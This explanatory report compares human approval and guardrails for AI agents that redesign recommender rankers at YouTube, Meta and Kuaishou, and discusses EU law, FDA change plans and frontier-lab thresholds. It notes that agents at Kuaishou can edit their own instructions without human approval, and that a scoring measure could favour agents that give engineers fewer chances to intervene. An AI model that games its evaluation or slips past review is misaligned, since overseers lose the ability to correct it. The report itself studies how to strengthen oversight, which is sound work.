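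An automated loop can lose such an independent check by using it as a reward. YouTube's agents can use survey answers when they write a reward, and Facebook learned of a problem in 2018 partly from surveys. If an agent adds survey answers to the reward, the ranker will learn to recommend whatever gets good answers, and later improvement in those answers will be weaker evidence that people are better off. To keep surveys as a check, YouTube would have to keep some questions out of the reward and hidden from the agents.

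## Who approves the changes, and what the law requires

Someone at a company has to decide which measures an agent may never see or edit, and have the authority to enforce that decision. YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou all leave such decisions to people, but they ask for human approval at very different points. European law covers the rankers in some detail but has no rules written for agents that redesign them. Its general duties therefore have to be applied to engineering that their drafters probably did not have in mind.

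### Five systems compared

The table is based on the developers' own descriptions: Wang and colleagues for YouTube, Li and colleagues for Meta's search ranker, *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* and Meta's blog post for its advertising rankers, and *AgentX* for Kuaishou.

| | YouTube | Meta search | Meta ads, A-MLE | Meta ads, Ranking Engineer Agent | Kuaishou, AgentX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
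| What software may change | Training method, structure, reward | Structure and training settings | Structure and training settings, in a separate copy of the code | Code of the advertising rankers only | Recommender code, permitted settings, and the agents' own instructions |
| Who sets the objective | Engineers, in the prompt | Engineers, as a fixed score | An engineer, for each session | Engineers direct the work; metric not named | People give a goal; the company sets the metrics |
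| Where a person must approve | At the end, on the live results | The final ranker | After every stage | Code access, plan, computing budget, final proposal | Each idea, the creation of a test, its expansion |
| Who starts live tests | The online agent | Engineers | Not described | Not described | The evaluation agent, once a person has created the test |
| Guardrails | Limits written in the prompt | None in the search; render time in the A/B test | Code checks, trial runs, checks for losses in single segments | Limits on computing; others not described | Severe damage blocks a change; moderate damage goes to a person |
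| Record and reversal | Journal of every configuration and result | One saved code change per accepted idea | Results in version-controlled files | Database of experiments | Record of every experiment; new features behind a switch |

Approval requirements range from those for Google's Discover agents, which need a person's review before every A/B test, to those for LinkedIn's 2018 program, which changed two weights every hour without any approval.

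### Approval at every stage or only at the ends

An A-MLE session stops four times for an engineer to review the work. After the agent proposes hypotheses, the engineer approves one or substitutes another. The engineer then confirms the list of experiments and the computing power they will use, and later checks the results and the statistics before the agent writes a proposal. Finally, the engineer revises the proposal and sends it through Meta's ordinary review. These stops are meant to catch errors early, such as an invented function before it wastes days of training, or a faulty evaluation before anyone writes a proposal that depends on it.

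Wang and colleagues describe a process in which YouTube's engineers take part only at the start and the end. Nobody has to read a new reward formula before a ranker trained on it makes recommendations to some users. The engineer who reviews the results can still block the release, but only after the test on users, and may see nothing in the metrics that prompts a close look at the formula.

Meta's search agent didn't wait for approvals either, but it could not reach users, which limited the risk. Engineers could still steer it, and in one case they shortened a phase of training so that the resulting rankers would stay practical to deploy. At the end, an engineer reviewed the accumulated model, which contained up to 325 accepted changes, a lot to judge at once. The agent had saved each change separately, so an engineer can rebuild the ranker step by step from the original to find which change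 introduced a fault, but only once somebody has noticed the fault.

Kuaishou has the most checks between an idea and the public. Besides the human approvals, a list of permitted settings keeps the agent from changing server controls, and a new configuration must run on a small share of traffic for a minimum period before wider release. But an edit to the agents' own instructions need only pass the replay test and a safety check, and the published procedure doesn't require a human to approve it. These edits are the part of AgentX closest to recursive self-improvement, but they get less human attention than a change to a ranking formula, even though a bad instruction can do more lasting damage.

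### Whether reviewers can keep up

Suppose a careful review of one experiment takes half an hour. At YouTube's old rate of up to ten experiments a week, review would take up to five hours. At the agents' rate of about a hundred, it would take about fifty hours, which is more than one engineer's working week. If the team kept spending five hours on review, each experiment would get about three minutes.

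Companies avoid this by having software filter the candidates first. Kuaishou's reviewers see only the ideas that a machine has shortlisted, and an engineer at YouTube need not study candidates that failed. If five of the hundred experiments reach a person, five hours is enough to spend an hour on each. But the experiments that pass have already done well on the metrics, so checking the same numbers again will rarely reveal a reason to reject them. The reviewer adds most by asking about effects that the metrics leave out, which takes longer than reading a results page.

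There is little evidence on how well people review these changes. None of the five accounts reports how many harmful changes reviewers caught or missed, but three of the published results provide indirect evidence.

At Kuaishou, only one in ten of the approved ideas that reached a live test qualified for release, so approval was a poor predictor of success. Reviewers may still have been good at removing dangerous or impractical ideas, which was part of their job.

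Meta's reviewers credited A-MLE's higher pass rate to better statistical analysis, clearer records of negative results and a breakdown of the effects by segment. These are signs of careful work, but a language model can also write a tidy document about a weak idea. The paper doesn't compare how accepted proposals from agents and from engineers later performed with users, which would show whether the agents' proposals were better or just better written. The reviewers did not approve everything, and results were mixed for three of the five families of techniques, including optimiser changes and larger models.

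The third result is Kuaishou's scoring rule for its coding agent, which has eight measures. One measure, worth 18% of the score, gives the agent full marks if nobody had to intervene and zero if anybody did. This is a reasonable measure of automation, but if Kuaishou used it to choose between versions of the agent, it would favour a version that gave engineers fewer occasions to intervene, including occasions when they would have been right to do so.

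A company could directly measure how well its reviewers catch faults by slipping known ones into the queue. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. No such estimate exists now, so even a rough one would be an improvement. Repeating the test after the number of experiments rises would show whether reviewers had become less attentive.

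### The Digital Services Act

The main European law on recommenders is the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these services, and those it has designated include YouTube, Google Search, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok. The DSA does not cover Kuaishou's Chinese app.

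| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms the main parameters of its recommenders, why they matter, and how users can change them |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include testing and adapting its recommenders |
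| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators data, explain to them how its recommenders work and how it tests them, and give approved researchers access to data |

Article 27 applies to all but small platforms, and the other five only to the very large ones.

For automated redesign, the most important words in Article 34 are "critical impact", which the Act does not define. YouTube's switch from one optimiser to another would hardly qualify, but a new reward might, because it changes the outcome the ranker is optimised for. A long series of small changes is harder to judge. A company could reasonably decide that none of a hundred launches had a critical impact and never carry out a special assessment, even though the ranker served people quite differently by the end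 of the year. The yearly assessment should catch that in principle, if somebody compares the rankers from the start and end of the year instead of relying on the separate decisions about each launch.

The yearly audit has a similar weakness. At a hundred experiments a week, about 5,200 take place between audits, so an auditor can examine only a sample of them or the process that chooses among them. The agents' records would help, because a journal that lists every candidate with its explanation and result is better evidence than most engineering teams leave behind. Article 40 also lets the Commission ask a company to explain how it tests its algorithms.

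Researchers would gain less from Article 40, which gives them a right to data. Stored data can show how people behaved under the ranker they had. But finding out whether an outer loop selects for changed users requires randomly assigning people to different rankers, and the Act doesn't give researchers the right to run such an experiment.

### Enforcement against engagement-based feeds

In 2026 the Commission applied these duties to recommender design in three cases. Its findings in all three are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. They concern risk assessment (Article 34) and risk reduction (Article 35).

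In February 2026, after examining TikTok's risk assessment reports and internal data, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm from endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In the Commission's view, TikTok had also disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

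In July it reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook, in proceedings that began in May 2024. Its examples of the changes Meta would need to make included recommenders that focus less on engagement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. The Free Press Journal's *EU Asks Meta To Alter Addictive Features On Instagram, Facebook* reports that Meta disagreed and said the findings overlooked its protections for teenagers, including accounts that let parents cap screen time at 15 minutes a day.

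The most recent case deals most directly with the ranker itself. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* described a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image the more a person interacts with them. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the Commission suggested TikTok give more weight to what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to reach, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

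An unnamed Commission official called this the first direct challenge to the engagement-based model of recommendation, according to the Armenian news report *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (mitk.am, 2026). The report also quotes an official as saying that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the feed without personalisation. If so, the choice that Article 38 guarantees protects very few users, and the safety of the rest depends on the default ranker. The Commission had by then accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, although a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

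These cases are relevant to YouTube's and Meta's agents because the duties apply to the recommender regardless of who, or what, designed it. They also show a limit of rules about which signals a ranker may use. Suppose a regulator made a company remove viewing time from its ranker, but an outer loop still selected rankers by total time in the app. The loop would tend to select rankers that kept people watching by other means, such as by predicting replays or late-night visits. To work as intended, the remedy would have to cover the metric used to select rankers as well as the data the ranker uses.

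### The AI Act and systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly with systems that change, but its relevant provisions apply only to "high-risk" systems. Before selling or using one, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among others.

- **Article 3(23)** defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee in that assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.
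- **Article 43(4)** requires a new assessment after such a modification. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, where changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count.
- **Article 15(4)** covers feedback loops. The provider of a system that continues to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

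Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act could almost describe a ranker trained on clicks that its own recommendations produced, but it doesn't cover most platform recommenders. It applies only to high-risk uses, which the Act lists by area, including education, employment, credit and policing. Recommending videos is not on the list. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out.

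Employment is the most likely exception. The list includes systems intended for recruitment, and mentions placing targeted job advertisements. A ranker that determines who sees which vacancy on LinkedIn or Facebook could therefore be high-risk even if the ranker for ordinary posts is not. A company that let agents redesign such a ranker would need to describe their possible changes in advance. This is easy for a program that sets two weights within fixed limits, but much harder for an agent meant to find structures that no engineer has thought of.

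Article 5 of the Act applies more widely. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and it bans exploiting vulnerabilities such as age. A recommender could break these bans, but proving it would require evidence of both the technique and the harm, and the published simulations of manipulative rankers provide no evidence of either on any real platform. The Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as Gemini and Claude, but these duties do not require anyone to approve a ranker that such a model helped to write.

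### Approving a plan instead of every change

American regulation of medical devices has a more developed version of the idea in Article 43(4). A manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before it makes a significant change to an approved device. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that improves with data. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

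Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, a developer's plan for changes should have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that marks possible tumours on lung scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The protocol might require a test on 2,000 scans that the developers have never used, and forbid release if the program finds fewer than 92% of the known tumours. Retraining the program to look for heart disease would fall outside the plan, because that would change the device's purpose.

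A similar plan for YouTube's ranker could permit new optimisers and new structures up to a certain size. It could require a retest of each apparent winner, a minimum length for live tests, and a permanent group of users who keep the old ranker. It could set the guardrails as statistical rules. For example, if satisfaction in surveys may fall by at most 0.1%, the whole confidence interval for the change has to lie above −0.1%. A measured change of −0.02% with an interval from −0.09% to 0.05% would pass, but a change of +0.01% with an interval from −0.15% to 0.17% would fail because the test was too small to rule out a fall of more than 0.1%. New rewards, new north star metrics and looser guardrails would need fresh approval because they change what the ranker is for.

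The comparison is limited because a biopsy can eventually show whether a mark on a scan was a tumour, but no similar test can show whether a video was the right one to recommend. No agency approves video rankers before release, so a company would have to adopt such a plan voluntarily or a legislature would have to require it. The plan's usefulness would also depend on what its protocol measured. If the protocol measured only watch time, changes that caused the problem the plan was supposed to prevent could receive official approval.

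### Thresholds for automated AI research

The large AI developers have written their own rules for dangerous capabilities, and three of them include thresholds for automated AI research. They revise these documents often, and the wording described here comes from the 2025 editions.

| Document | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | A model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at comparable cost |
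| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High": as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic; a higher level covers a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | None; the framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |

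These thresholds concern what a general-purpose model can do. When a company finds that a model has crossed one, it strengthens its security or safeguards for that model. None of the documents requires a review when an agent changes a recommender, so in that sense they do not cover the systems at YouTube, Meta or Kuaishou.

Google's wording comes closest to covering these systems. YouTube's ranker is a machine-learning system, so if agents took over all the work of building it, somebody could argue that they had automated a team "focused on improving AI". But the framework is about progress towards more powerful general models, and engineers at YouTube still do part of the work.

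Neither Anthropic's framework nor Meta's covers Meta's search ranker. Anthropic assesses its model, which redesigned the ranker, against its own thresholds, but Meta decides what the agent may change and when the ranker goes live. Meta's framework had no threshold for AI research. This division of responsibility is defensible while the agents improve only rankers, but it would be harder to defend for a system like KernelEvolve, which Meta says already uses its own records to train language models.

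The ranking systems could still help the people who apply these thresholds. A system like YouTube's has months of records from real work, including how often the agents' launches beat those of engineers, which a company could use to judge how much research a model can do.

### How much review is enough

Companies have a good argument for light review, and Meta's advertising business illustrates it. Lees and Martin Montull describe thousands of engineers running thousands of experiments at once, too many for any committee to read. Instead, software tests every draft offline and blocks it if the model doesn't run, its input data don't exist or it would use too much computing. Drafts that pass go through a small trial and a risk score, then roll out gradually while health checks run. The system also has a "Big Red Button" for emergencies.

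Most changes to a search or recommendation system are small, engineers can undo them quickly, and a live test is a better way to judge them than an expert's opinion. Slow approval also delays repairs and improvements that users would welcome. The same checks work equally well on code from a person or an agent.

The failures that Lees and Martin Montull list are wrong predictions, outages, and faults in assigning users or measuring results. These mostly show up within hours or days, but harm to users can take months to appear. The experiment on X suggests that restoring the old ranker may not reverse that harm. Lees and Martin Montull also mention that shared ownership can leave no one responsible. Agents could make this worse, because an engineer who only approved a change may feel less responsible for it than one who wrote it.

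Approval doesn't have to work the same way for every change. Automatic checks and a live test seem sufficient for a new optimiser or a faster training method, because neither alters what the ranker is supposed to achieve. A person should read each new reward before users are exposed to it, and should also review changes to guardrails, to the metrics that select rankers, and to the agents' instructions. This would add a modest amount of work at launch. Of the seven results that Wang and colleagues report for YouTube's watch page in the conference version of their paper, only two involved the reward. Reading every reward that the agents propose for live testing would take more time, and a company that couldn't spare it could run fewer reward experiments instead.
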